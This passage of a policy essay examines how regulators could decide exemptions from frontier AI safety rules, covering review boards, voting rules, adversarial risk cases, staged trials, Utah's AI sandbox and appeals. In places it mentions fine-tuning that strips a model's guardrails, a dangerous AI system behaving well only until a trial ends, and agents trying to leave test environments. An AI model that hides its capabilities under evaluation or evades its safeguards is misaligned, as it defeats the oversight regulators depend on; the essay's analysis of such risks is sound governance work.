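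The more serious weakness was that members served "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them, for up to eight consecutive years, so the governor could have dismissed five of the nine at any time. A member who expects to be dismissed for voting against a large employer in the state isn't really free of outside influence, even if the statute requires it. A board that decides exemptions needs members who serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for misconduct or incapacity.

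It would also need to see the evidence. *SB 1047* gave auditors the unredacted material they needed and let the attorney general ask for unredacted safety protocols and audit reports, but it gave the board no similar right. That may not matter much to a body that approves general guidance, but a board that had to decide whether one model was safe would be guessing without the evidence.

### What to leave to politicians

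Politicians have a better claim than scientists to decide how much risk the public should accept. No amount of expertise in virology can settle whether one wrongful grant is worth six correct ones. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a "democratic deficit" in AI governance, because industry bodies are settling questions of value that should belong to people who answer to the public. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be subject to the system they propose.)

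But a political office is poorly suited to judging a particular model. It has few technical staff, its members need donors and good press, and rejected applicants know whom to lobby. The proposed SANDBOX Act would let a White House office override agencies that refuse waivers. The standard for exempting small refineries has already changed from one administration to the next.

Elected politicians could sensibly set the acceptable risk before they know who will apply, and someone else could then decide whether each model meets it. The politicians could set that risk by stating how many wrongful refusals they would tolerate to prevent one wrongful grant. That number determines how many votes an exemption should need.

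### Licensed private bodies

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes that private organisations do most of the judging. A government commission would license several of them to write safety standards and certify developers that met them. Certification would be voluntary. A certified developer could not be sued for damages under tort law when other people caused harm by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This would protect developers from lawsuits rather than exempt them from safety requirements, but the same arrangement could be used to decide exemptions.

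Ball argues that specialised private bodies would know more about developers than a government regulator could, and that competition would keep their procedures cheap. The danger is that developers will all choose the most lenient body. Ball answers that if the commission catches a body behaving negligently, it can revoke that body's licence, and every developer the body certified loses its protection.

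The commission's threat to revoke a lenient body's licence might work for exemptions as follows. Suppose a strict body passes 80% of low-risk models and 20% of high-risk ones, a lenient body passes everything, and an exemption is worth $50m. A low-risk developer can expect $40m from the strict body, so it will prefer the lenient one unless there is at least a 20% chance that the commission will revoke the lenient body's licence straight away. A high-risk developer can expect only $10m from the strict body, so it will accept up to an 80% chance of revocation. If the chance is between 20% and 80%, only high-risk developers will stay with the lenient body, so the threat separates the two groups rather well.

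But the chance of revocation would have to be high. If the commission acted only after a catastrophe, and even a high-risk model had only a one-in-1,000 chance of causing one, developers would have little reason to worry. So the commission has to find lenient bodies through its own audits, which Ball provides for. It also has to be willing to punish developers that have done nothing wrong. If one body had certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would be so disruptive that the commission might be reluctant to do it. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could limit each private regulator's share of the market, which would make the threat of revocation more believable.

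Their own proposal is a regulatory market like the one Bova and colleagues modelled. Unlike in Ball's scheme, developers would have to buy the services of a private regulator, which would keep its licence only if it met the government's targets, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark would have a group of experts judge whether each private testing company's methods justified "high confidence" that a model was not vulnerable to misuse. So the government would still need an expert board for the most dangerous models. The board would assess the testers rather than the models, and it would have no record of disasters to judge them by.

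California made a cautious start on private verification when SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A developer may pay one at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also have procedures for suspending or removing an organisation for reasons including conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and poor cybersecurity.

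The law comes, at least loosely, from the same circle as Ball's proposal. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the source of the bill. But SB 813 leaves out the reward meant to attract developers. An audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle the case. An earlier version, as the California Assembly described it, would have created a commission to publish both minimum and more demanding standards, but the legislature dropped that too.

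SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire a verification organisation, and it gives the organisations no power to demand documents, so they will see only what their clients agree to show them. They must report each year on their methods and on changes in their funding, but they don't have to publish reasons for individual assessments. These limits make them unsuitable for deciding exemptions, but a regulator could accept a report from one as evidence in an application and have its own reviewers decide.

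Ball suggests that the protection from lawsuits could apply only to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500m. Exemption decisions could be divided similarly, with a private body handling exemptions from safeguards against modest harms, such as a chatbot's bad financial advice, and a public board deciding cases in which one mistake could kill thousands.

### How many votes a grant should need

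Suppose three reviewers examine each application in the invented example. Each correctly identifies a model as low-risk or high-risk 80% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The regulator could require approval from one particular reviewer, from a majority, or from all three. The last column shows what happens if the safeguard averts $2,500m of expected harm for a high-risk model instead of $300m.

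| What a grant requires | Low-risk models exempted | High-risk models exempted | Average result per applicant | Average result at $2,500m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 20% | +$15.6m | −$72.4m |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 48.8% | +$7.3m | −$207.4m |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 10.4% | +$23.5m | −$22.3m |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.8% | +$16.0m | +$12.5m |
| Two of three, plus an official | 71.7% | 2.1% | +$21.9m | +$12.7m |

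Under the majority rule, for instance, the chance that at least two reviewers are right is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%. The average result is then 0.8 × 0.896 × 40 − 0.2 × 0.104 × 250, or about $23.5m.

With the original figures, majority rule is best. Unanimity nearly eliminates wrongful grants but refuses almost half of the low-risk models. When a wrongful grant costs $2,450m, unanimity is better despite those refusals, and majority rule does worse than refusing every applicant.

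The reason is easier to see in odds. Before the review, the odds that a model is low-risk are 4 to 1. A reviewer is four times as likely to approve a low-risk model as a high-risk one, so each vote to grant multiplies the odds by four. Each vote to refuse divides them by four. A 2–1 vote to grant leaves odds of 16 to 1, and a 3–0 vote leaves 256 to 1. An exemption is worthwhile if the odds exceed the cost of a wrongful grant divided by the $40m gained from a correct one. That ratio is about 6 to 1 in the original example and 61 to 1 in the more dangerous one. A 2–1 majority is enough as long as a wrongful grant costs less than $640m, or 16 times $40m.

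A bigger board therefore doesn't by itself make a narrow vote more convincing, because the odds depend on the margin between the two sides. If nine equally good reviewers split 5–4, the odds are 16 to 1, the same as after a 2–1 vote. A nine-member board handling the more dangerous models should require at least 6–3, which gives odds of 256 to 1. The rules for *SB 1047*'s board did not specify a voting rule.

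The bottom row of the table adds an official who is also right 80% of the time and must agree to any grant. This arrangement does nearly as well as a majority when the stakes are low and slightly better than unanimity when they are high, so it suits a regulator that is unsure how much harm a model could do. It resembles the FDA's system, except that the FDA can approve a drug its committee opposed. For dangerous AI models, the official should be able to refuse an exemption the panel supports, but not grant one the panel opposes.

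The "any one of three" row shows what would happen if a developer could apply to three private bodies in turn and stop at the first approval. Nearly half of the high-risk models would be approved, even though each body is as accurate as before. Private bodies should therefore have to tell the regulator about every application they reject, and a developer rejected by one should not be able to start over with another.

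These figures depend on the reviewers making independent mistakes, which they often won't. If all three read the same file from the developer, and it leaves out the test that the model failed, they will all make the same mistake. If their errors always coincide, three votes carry no more information than one, and every voting rule produces the same $15.6m as a single reviewer. At the higher stakes, the result is a loss of $72.4m, even though every grant is unanimous.

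Suppose that in some fraction of cases the reviewers all rely on the same source, which is right 80% of the time, and that they judge independently in the rest. At the higher stakes, requiring unanimity stops being worthwhile once that fraction passes about 15%. The regulator should therefore give each reviewer different evidence in addition to the application. One could rerun the tests, another could read the developer's internal records, and the third could interview the staff who built the model. Each should write down a conclusion before hearing the others.

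Capture can be just as damaging. If one of the three reviewers always votes for the applicant, majority rule yields only $12.7m in the original example, less than a single honest reviewer would achieve. Unanimity yields $18.5m, because each of the two honest reviewers can still block an exemption. If one reviewer instead always votes to refuse, unanimity stops every exemption, while majority rule again yields $18.5m. A regulator that fears industry influence more than reviewers who refuse everything therefore has a reason to prefer unanimity, even where the basic calculation favours majority rule.

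Unanimity can also lead reviewers to vote against their own findings. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer pointed out in 1998 that a juror's vote matters under unanimity only if all the others have voted the same way. Suppose a reviewer thinks the model is high-risk. Her vote will change the outcome only if both colleagues think it is low-risk, and in that case the combined odds are 16 to 1 in its favour. With the original figures that is enough for a grant, so she may reason that she should vote yes despite her own findings. If all three reason this way, the rule no longer protects anyone. At the higher stakes, 16 to 1 is not enough, and she does best to vote according to what she found. A regulator should therefore require unanimity when the stakes are high enough to need it, not simply to look careful, and should publish each reviewer's findings alongside the vote.

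### Paying someone to argue the other side

Even reviewers who work separately may all overlook a danger that the developer didn't mention. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, recommend that an independent team write a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, for the regulator to read alongside the developer's safety case. They compare this to putting the AI system on trial. Ideally, the process would include several rounds of argument and a meeting in person, somewhat like those of the FDA's committees.

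The idea comes partly from a military accident. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long. He proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases, so that people would look for ways an aircraft could fail rather than reasons to think it wouldn't.

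A risk case can be much shorter than the safety case it is meant to refute. Suppose a developer argues that its model can't help with a biological weapon. Clymer and colleagues explain that such an argument usually rests on "proxy tasks", harmless tasks that a model would have to manage before it could manage the dangerous one. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after being trained on them. But users might try something else, such as giving the model better software tools. If the opposing team gets the model to complete the tasks this way, it has refuted the argument with one demonstration. If the team can't, the regulator gains evidence that the developer's own failure couldn't provide, because the opposing team wanted to succeed.

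In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole give a reason not to hire one neutral investigator to look for evidence on both sides. They consider investigators whose pay can depend only on the decision, because nobody can observe how hard they looked.

Suppose a search for convincing evidence of safety costs $1m and succeeds 40% of the time, and so does a search for evidence of danger. If the regulator receives evidence on only one side, it decides for that side. If it receives evidence on both sides or neither, it postpones the decision. A neutral investigator who earns a reward whenever the regulator decides has a 40% chance of earning it by doing one search. Doing both raises the chance only to 48%, because the second search may find evidence that cancels the first. For those extra 8 percentage points to cover the $1m cost of the second search, the reward has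 to be $12.5m, so the regulator pays $6m on average for $2m of work.

Two advocates cost the regulator less than one neutral investigator. One advocate earns a reward only if the regulator grants the exemption, and the other only if it refuses. Each wins 24% of the time, so a reward of about $4.2m covers the cost of a search, and the regulator pays $2m in total on average. If each search succeeded half the time, no reward of this kind would persuade a neutral investigator to do both searches, because the second would not make a decision more likely.

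A developer with $50m at stake in an exemption decision will already argue that its model is safe, so the regulator only has to fund a team to argue the opposite. Suppose the team costs $1m per application, proves the danger in 60% of high-risk models, and never does so for a low-risk model. If the regulator grants an exemption whenever the team fails to prove danger, society gains $12m per applicant before paying the team, compared with nothing if the regulator refuses everyone. If the team identifies only 20% of high-risk models, the regulator should keep refusing everyone. The regulator therefore needs to measure how often the team identifies high-risk models, perhaps with the same planted models that it uses to test auditors.

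Paying the team only when it wins also has drawbacks. The team would earn nothing once high-risk developers stopped applying, the same problem that Bova and colleagues found with bounties for auditors. Dewatripont and Tirole assume that advocates can hide evidence but not invent it, but an AI red team could exaggerate, for example by presenting a textbook answer as a step towards a weapon. A flat fee, with a bonus for each finding that the reviewers can reproduce, would reduce both problems.

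A real opponent also needs resources. Clymer and colleagues want at least as much expert effort to go into the risk case as into the safety case, and suggest that regulators fund the teams. Matching the developer's effort may be unrealistic when it has hundreds of researchers who built the model. The opposing team should at least have the same access to the model as the developer's own testers, and enough time to use it.

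### Cost, delay and scarce experts

The simplest objection to all this is cost. In the original example, replacing one reviewer with a majority of three is worth another $7.9m per applicant, so it pays as long as the two extra reviewers cost less than that. Increasing the panel from three to five is worth a further $3.8m. For comparison, *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits. Staff cost more, but an applicant that stands to save $50m can afford a fee that covers several reviewers.

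The argument doesn't hold for small exemptions. If every amount in the example were a hundredth as large, the two extra reviewers together would be worth $79,000, which would hardly pay for a few weeks of an expert's time. So a single official could decide small requests, such as whether a developer gets another month to file a report.

Under a majority rule, the regulator can also save money by starting with two reviewers and calling in a third only if they disagree, which happens 32% of the time. This gives the same decisions with an average of 2.3 reviewers. But a third reviewer called in this way starts late, and developers complain about delay at least as much as about fees.

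While reviewers deliberate, low-risk developers keep paying for a safeguard they don't need. Suppose an exemption would end on a fixed date a year from now, and its harms and benefits would build up evenly over the year. A majority vote of three reviewers is then better than an immediate decision by one, provided it takes no more than about four months longer. A three-person panel that took six months would be worse than one competent official deciding immediately. The reviewers can save time by working in parallel and by starting while the developer is still finishing its tests.

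The hardest objection to answer is that too few people are qualified. Most of those who understand frontier models well have worked for a company that builds them, and many still own its shares. Ball expects the same problem in private bodies and suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the bodies' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background. Strict rules like these will exclude some of the best candidates.

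Regulators have good reason to be strict about who votes. Suppose a regulator has two honest reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, and must choose a third from a leading expert who will always side with the applicant and an independent reviewer who is right only 70% of the time. Under majority rule, the panel yields $20.8m per applicant with the independent reviewer and $12.7m with the expert. Independence can't fully make up for lower competence, since three reviewers who are each right 70% of the time yield $14.3m, slightly less than a single reviewer who is right 80% of the time.

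The regulator can still learn from experts who have a stake in the decision without giving them a vote. The FDA's drug committees include an industry representative who joins the discussion but doesn't vote, and an AI panel could hear from interested experts on the same terms. Independent experts may also be scarce partly because of money. METR's investigators got free computing credits from OpenAI, the company they were investigating, and used a model from the same family as the ones that had carried out the attack. If regulators paid for the computing power and offered reviewers salaries closer to those at the companies, more people could afford to be independent.

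## Granting an exemption in stages, with conditions and an end date

A panel can read all the evidence, vote sensibly and still not know how dangerous a model is. The developer may not know either, or it may sincerely disagree with the panel. The regulator can then grant a small exemption, learn from it and decide again, instead of granting or refusing the whole request. This works well for some dangers and very badly for others.

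### A limited test, then a second decision

Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer whose AI product may harm people who do not use it. In the first of two periods, the developer either sells the product to everyone or tests it on a limited group. In the second, it sees the results and then expands or withdraws the product. Harm grows in proportion to the number of users. The developer sincerely expects less harm than the rest of society does.

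In this model, a tax on harm works only if the developer and society agree about the risk. In the earlier example, the developer put the chance that its model was low-risk at 95%, while the regulator put it at 70%. Without the safeguard, the developer expects $24.5m of harm, so it would rather risk the tax than spend $50m on the safeguard. The regulator expects $97m of harm, so it wants the safeguard.

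The government could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. That is enough for the second decision, because the government can set the tax at zero for a product it wants on the market and take all the revenue from one it doesn't. But the tax cannot get every developer to run a test of the right size. An optimistic developer expects more from its product, so it values the test more and wants to run it on more people.

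In an invented case with a population of 100 million, a test on 10 million people would certainly reveal the risk, and a test on 2.5 million would have a 50% chance of revealing it. If the regulator expects a later benefit per person worth a tenth of the net harm per test user, Guerreiro and colleagues' formula gives a best test size of 2.5 million. A developer that expects twice the later benefit would choose 10 million. To correct this, the regulator would have to set a higher tax for more optimistic developers, who would respond by pretending to be as worried as the regulator.

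The solution is to limit the size of the test directly. If the regulator already expects the benefits to exceed the harm, it allows a full release. Otherwise, it sets a maximum number of test users, looks at the results, and then either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because every optimistic developer wants a test at least as large as the limit and will therefore test up to it. The rule also works when a developer could not pay for all the harm it caused.

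Developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the example of Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, which was meant to produce information about the risks before a wider release.

The test is not designed to catch applicants that lie, though, because in the model the developer and the regulator see the same results and neither knew them beforehand. An applicant that knows its AI system is dangerous could behave unusually well until the trial ends, so the regulator still needs the fines and independent checks.

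### Limits that follow the regulator's own evidence

A developer will usually learn more from a trial than the regulator does, and may soon ask for a higher limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, explain why the developer's growing confidence is not a good enough reason to raise the limit. In their model, a laboratory develops a technology step by step, for example by training larger models, and learns privately about the dangers. The regulator does not know what the laboratory will learn, or how quickly, so they look for the rule that does best in the worst case.

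The best rule charges the laboratory a fixed fee to take part, adds no further charge up to a limit, and bans going beyond it. Below the limit, the laboratory can stop if it learns something alarming. Because the laboratory is always more willing to continue than the regulator, the regulator would also want to stop whenever the laboratory does. But the laboratory may want to continue when the regulator would want it to stop, so the limit has to be firm.

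Suppose a high-risk model could cause $3bn of harm and its developer would bear a tenth of it. The developer gains from skipping the $50m safeguard once it is 84% sure that its model is low-risk, but society gains only if the chance is nearly 99%. A developer that wants to continue therefore reveals only that it is at least 84% sure.

The worst case for the regulator is a long period without bad news, during which the laboratory becomes just confident enough to keep going. Such a period is also likely if the danger is a rare disaster. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a firm limit, the possible loss to society can grow without bound.

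The limit can move only when the regulator's own beliefs change. In practice, a developer's data can count once the regulator has checked it. The regulator should also work out how much a period without noticed incidents should change its beliefs. If a high-risk model in the running example had a 10% chance each month of causing an incident that the regulator would notice, and a low-risk model never caused one, five months without an incident would be enough to justify an exemption. If the monthly chance were 1%, it would take 45 months.

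Guerreiro and colleagues assume that withdrawing a product ends the harm, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that development is irreversible, since people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. If a release cannot be reversed, Guerreiro and colleagues' two stages become one, and the regulator should allow the release only if it already expects the benefits to exceed the harm. In the running example, the regulator would therefore refuse everyone.

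### What a 5% trial is worth

Suppose the regulator lets each applicant drop the safeguard for 5% of its users. The trial costs nothing, finishes quickly and fully reveals whether the model is low-risk. If harm scales with users, a high-risk model costs society $12.5m before the regulator ends the exemption, instead of $250m. A low-risk model then gets a full exemption, worth $40m. The average net benefit is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 12.5, or $29.5m per applicant, close to the $32m the regulator could achieve with perfect information.

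But if one user can cause the whole harm, and does so during the trial, limiting the trial to 5% of users does not help. The average becomes 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 250, or −$18m, the same as exempting everyone. The regulator has learned the truth too late to use it. Here are the results for three levels of exposure, with the original harm and with ten times as much:

| Share of the full loss that occurs during the trial | Average result at $300m of harm | Average result at $3bn of harm |
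|---|---|---|
| 5% | +$29.5m | +$2.5m |
| 50% | +$7m | −$263m |
| 100% | −$18m | −$558m |

The trial must also be informative. If it identified only 60% of high-risk models and the regulator then exempted every other model, the average at $300m of harm would fall from $29.5m to $10.5m. If it identified fewer than 38%, the regulator would do better to refuse every applicant.

A trial that only waits for a disaster would be reckless, and it would give the regulator almost no information. Suppose a high-risk model had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and a trial with 5% of users carried 5% of that chance. The model would pass without a disaster 19,999 times out of 20,000. A regulator who was 80% confident that the model was not high-risk would be 80.001% confident after a clean result. The trial therefore has to measure more frequent events, such as users getting past the model's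 refusals or an agent trying to leave its test environment.

The regulator can reduce the danger by limiting access to vetted users, but how vetted biologists use the model will reveal little about what a terrorist might do with it. Experts would have to simulate a terrorist's attempts under controlled conditions, as in the tests before the decision.

Some exemptions cannot be granted in stages by limiting the number of users. The developer in the short safety case wanted to use ordinary commercial security, and a thief would take the whole model even if it had few customers. A shorter exemption would give thieves less time, but if nobody stole the model, the regulator would learn almost nothing about what a thief could have done with it. In this case, the regulator should settle that question by testing the model while the required security is still in place.

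### Sandboxes in Utah, Britain and the EU

Governments already run limited trials called regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Utah's is particularly flexible. Under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" that lets a company use AI in ways a state law or rule would otherwise prevent. The company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, a plan for monitoring the risks, and suitable limits on the test's size and length. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by a year each time.

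Before January 2026, Utah had made agreements covering a mental health app for teenagers and a tool for diagnosing dental conditions, according to Mondaq's *Utah Approves AI For Prescription Refill Process*. That month it made one with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. According to Mondaq's *Testing The Boundaries Of Artificial Intelligence In Care Delivery*, clinicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the AI may approve renewals in the class by itself, with some checks afterwards. The pilot excludes controlled substances, drugs for pain management and injections, among others.

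Reviewing 250 renewals should reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 1,000, there would be a 78% chance that the first 250 contained none. The later checks therefore matter at least as much as the first stage.

Deseret News (2026) reported that some of the evidence came from Doctronic itself, which gave regulators a comparison of its AI with human clinicians on 500 urgent care cases. Urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, so even an excellent result would not have shown that the AI was ready to renew them.

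In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late. It strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. In its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. Whoever was right about the risk, the state could have heard these objections before it signed the agreement.

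Doctronic was still among Utah's pilots in October, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). That month Utah announced three more, for prescription refills, acne treatment and pelvic floor physiotherapy (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). In the refill pilot, clinicians at first check each refill before it reaches the patient, and in later phases check only afterwards. Utah also brought in outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). The evaluators could give the state its own evidence for deciding when to move a pilot to the next stage.

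A state can waive only its own rules. Federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic has an agreement with Utah but no formal exemption from the FDA, which could therefore intervene later without having to revoke anything.

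In October 2025, the British government proposed a broader scheme, the AI Growth Lab. It would let companies test AI products in real conditions, in sectors such as health care and housing, while the government temporarily relaxed or changed particular regulations. As first proposed, the lab would not relax protections such as safety rules, fundamental rights and workers' rights. These limits would probably rule out most exemptions from frontier safety requirements, so the lab seems better suited to rules that block useful products by accident.

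The EU's AI Act uses sandboxes mainly to help companies comply. The original text gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to have at least one running. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company applies, agrees a plan, tests its system under supervision and receives an exit report it can use as evidence in later audits. Participation is voluntary. If a company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities will not fine it for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for any damage. Buscemi and colleagues also expect some temporary relief from duties such as record-keeping, though they stress that their reading of the law is provisional.

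These schemes mostly cover products that harm one patient or customer at a time and that an official can switch off. So far they offer little evidence about frontier models. Even for prescriptions, a 99% rate of agreement between the AI and its reviewers could be reassuring or alarming, depending on what happened in the other 1%.

### Writing the conditions

The agreement with Doctronic is still a useful starting point for drafting an exemption. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lifts only the rules listed in a schedule and preserves injured patients' right to sue. Doctronic needs written permission to change its approved plan and must report every month how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about.

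The draft requires Doctronic to report harm to patients but sets no deadline, which an AI regulator should add. Doctronic must also send excerpts from a random sample of cases, but the company draws the sample itself. A regulator worried about selective reporting should draw it instead.

Suppose the developer in the short safety case has passed its tests and the regulator is ready to let it use ordinary commercial security. These conditions, again invented, could go in the decision:

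| Condition | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | The exemption lifts only the duty to protect the model against theft by well-funded criminals. All other duties and liabilities remain. |
| Model version | It covers only the model with the attached digital fingerprint, used with the listed tools and filters. |
| Access | The developer may offer the model only through its own service and may not publish the weights. |
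| Reporting | The developer reports any suspected theft within 24 hours, and all new test results on biology every month. |
| Suspension | The exemption stops if an evaluator finds that the model is better at the relevant laboratory work than the downloadable one, or if the developer misses a required report. The developer must then move the model to secure storage within 48 hours. |
| Expiry | It ends after 12 months or when the developer retires the model, whichever comes first. |
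| Renewal | The developer must apply at least 60 days before the end, with new tests by an evaluator that the regulator chooses. |

The access condition is there because the developer cannot recall published weights, so a regulator that allows publication has made a permanent decision even if the exemption has an end date.

The suspension condition will work only if the developer can comply in time. If the $50m safeguard takes six months to build and the regulator discovers the danger halfway through a one-year exemption, starting work on it then will not prevent any harm that year. The developer must either keep the safeguard ready or be able to withdraw the model at once. If keeping it ready costs more than $40m, the exemption is no longer worth granting even for a low-risk model.

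### When a changed model needs a new decision

Developers usually change a model within 12 months, and even small changes can greatly affect its safety. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safety guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that ordinary, harmless training data could weaken a model's safeguards, though less severely, so an honest developer could invalidate its own safety case without noticing.

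Giving a model new tools can change its risk without any retraining. A model that can only describe a cyberattack may be able to carry one out once it can run code. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that many techniques applied after training, including tool use, improved models as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and that some matched more than a twentyfold increase. A regulator that accepted a rebuttal because a model was barely above the compute threshold could find that the developer had made it much more capable within weeks.

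A digital fingerprint of the weights will reveal retraining, but it won't reveal that the developer has connected the model to new software. The exemption must therefore list the permitted tools, and the regulator needs access to records of which tools the model is using. Customers may also add tools, often without telling the developer. The original tests should include any tools that customers could easily connect, since no condition on the developer will stop customers from connecting them.

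The regulator could list the changes that end an exemption automatically, so that a minor change, such as a correction to the model's spelling, doesn't send the developer back to the decision board. The list would cover further training on subjects related to the danger, new tools that let the model act outside the conversation, weaker filters, access for new kinds of users, and a large increase in the computation the model uses for each answer. For other changes, the developer could notify the regulator and rerun a short, fixed set of tests.

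It should compare the results with those of the version the regulator approved, not last month's version. Suppose the regulator was 95% sure that the original was low-risk, and each minor update has an independent 1% chance of making a low-risk model high-risk. After ten updates, the regulator should be slightly less than 86% sure, which is too little to justify the exemption, even though each version may have looked almost identical to the one before.

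A developer that makes a listed change without permission should owe the original duty from the day of the change, not from the day someone notices.

### Suspension, expiry and renewal

The regulator should suspend an exemption when its confidence that the model is low-risk falls below the level it needed to grant the exemption, about 86% in the example. If it was 95% sure when it granted the exemption, any event about three times as likely with a high-risk model as with a low-risk one is enough to justify suspension, though it is far short of proof that the model is high-risk. The regulator can suspend first and investigate afterwards, because suspending a low-risk model for a month costs society about $3.3m, while exempting a high-risk model for another month costs about $21m.

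Automatic triggers help because officials may hesitate to suspend an exemption they granted. Where possible, the trigger should be something an outsider can observe, such as a failed spot check, so that the developer does not gain by reporting less.

Utah's office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. Under the Utah Code, participants should not expect a property right or a licence, which matters because American courts often require a hearing before a government takes a licence away. A frontier developer might be reluctant to rely on an exemption that can be revoked so easily, especially if dropping and rebuilding the safeguard were expensive. A fair compromise would be to let the regulator suspend an exemption immediately on safety grounds but require it to give reasons before revoking it permanently.

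An end date puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must produce new evidence of safety or go back to the ordinary rule when the exemption expires. Without an end date, officials who want to revoke the exemption must find evidence of danger, much of which the developer holds. A year without incidents should not be enough for renewal. The developer should repeat the important tests with the best methods then available, since a model that failed a task in 2026 might succeed with the software of 2027.

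An exemption is harder to refuse after several renewals, because by then customers will depend on the product and its developer will have built a business around the exemption. Utah limits exemptions to three years in total, after which the state must either change the law for everyone or let the old rule apply again. The proposed SANDBOX Act would delay that choice for much longer, because companies could renew its two-year waivers for up to ten years.

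## Appeals, deadlines and the correction of errors

Even a careful board makes mistakes. In the invented example, three reviewers deciding by majority wrongly refuse about 8 low-risk developers in every 100 applicants and wrongly exempt about 2 high-risk ones. They also correctly refuse about 18 high-risk developers, so about 32% of refused applicants deserved an exemption. An appeal would give these developers a second chance, but the 68% who were correctly refused may also appeal.

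### What the losing party knows

Shavell (1995) argues in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that appeals let society use what litigants know about mistaken decisions. The losing party often has a good idea whether the court was wrong. If losing parties appeal mainly when it was, the higher court can correct many mistakes while rehearing only a few cases. Shavell thinks this may be a better use of money than improving the first court.

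The argument applies well to exemptions because a refused developer usually knows more about its model than the board does. Suppose an exemption is worth $50m, and an appeal succeeds 90% of the time for a low-risk developer and 10% of the time for a high-risk one. An appeal is then worth $45m on average to the low-risk developer and $5m to the high-risk one. If the fee for appealing is between those amounts, only low-risk developers will appeal.

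These appeals would be worth about $3.0m to society per original applicant, before the cost of the hearings. Enlarging the board from three reviewers to five would be worth slightly more, $3.8m, but it would require 200 extra reviews for every 100 applicants, whereas appeals would require about eight hearings.

If appeals were free, high-risk developers would appeal as well. The appeal body would then wrongly exempt nearly two of them per 100 applicants, which would cost society more than it gained from the seven or eight low-risk developers that won. Here are the results for a fairly accurate appeal body and for one that can barely tell the two kinds of developer apart, treating the fee as money that changes hands:

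| Chance that an appeal succeeds | Fees that bring only low-risk appeals | Average result with such a fee | Average result if appeals are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals allowed | – | +$23.5m | +$23.5m |
| 90% if low-risk, 10% if high-risk | $5m to $45m | +$26.5m | +$22.0m |
| 60% if low-risk, 50% if high-risk | $25m to $30m | +$25.5m | +$3.1m |

With the less accurate body, the regulator would have to set the fee very precisely. For a developer that valued the exemption at $70m, the fee would have to be between $35m and $42m, so no single fee would suit both developers. If the regulator doubts that its appeal body is accurate, spending the money on the first decision would be safer.

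### Why the appeal body must still test each case

Suppose the fee is $20m and works as intended, so that only low-risk developers appeal. The appeal body might then skip the hearings and exempt everyone who pays. If it did, high-risk developers would appeal too, because they could get an exemption worth $50m for $20m. The fee deters high-risk developers only if the appeal body would reject most of those that appealed.

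Legal scholars have debated a version of this problem. In *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Edward Schwartz questioned Shavell's result that litigants bring only legitimate appeals. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996) traced the disagreement to his assumption that appeal judges consider only what happened at the trial and infer nothing from the decision to appeal. An exemption law could make that assumption a rule by requiring the appeal body to decide only on evidence about the model. The body would then sometimes refuse an exemption even though the decision to appeal gave it good reason to think the developer was low-risk, but the fee would still deter unjustified appeals.

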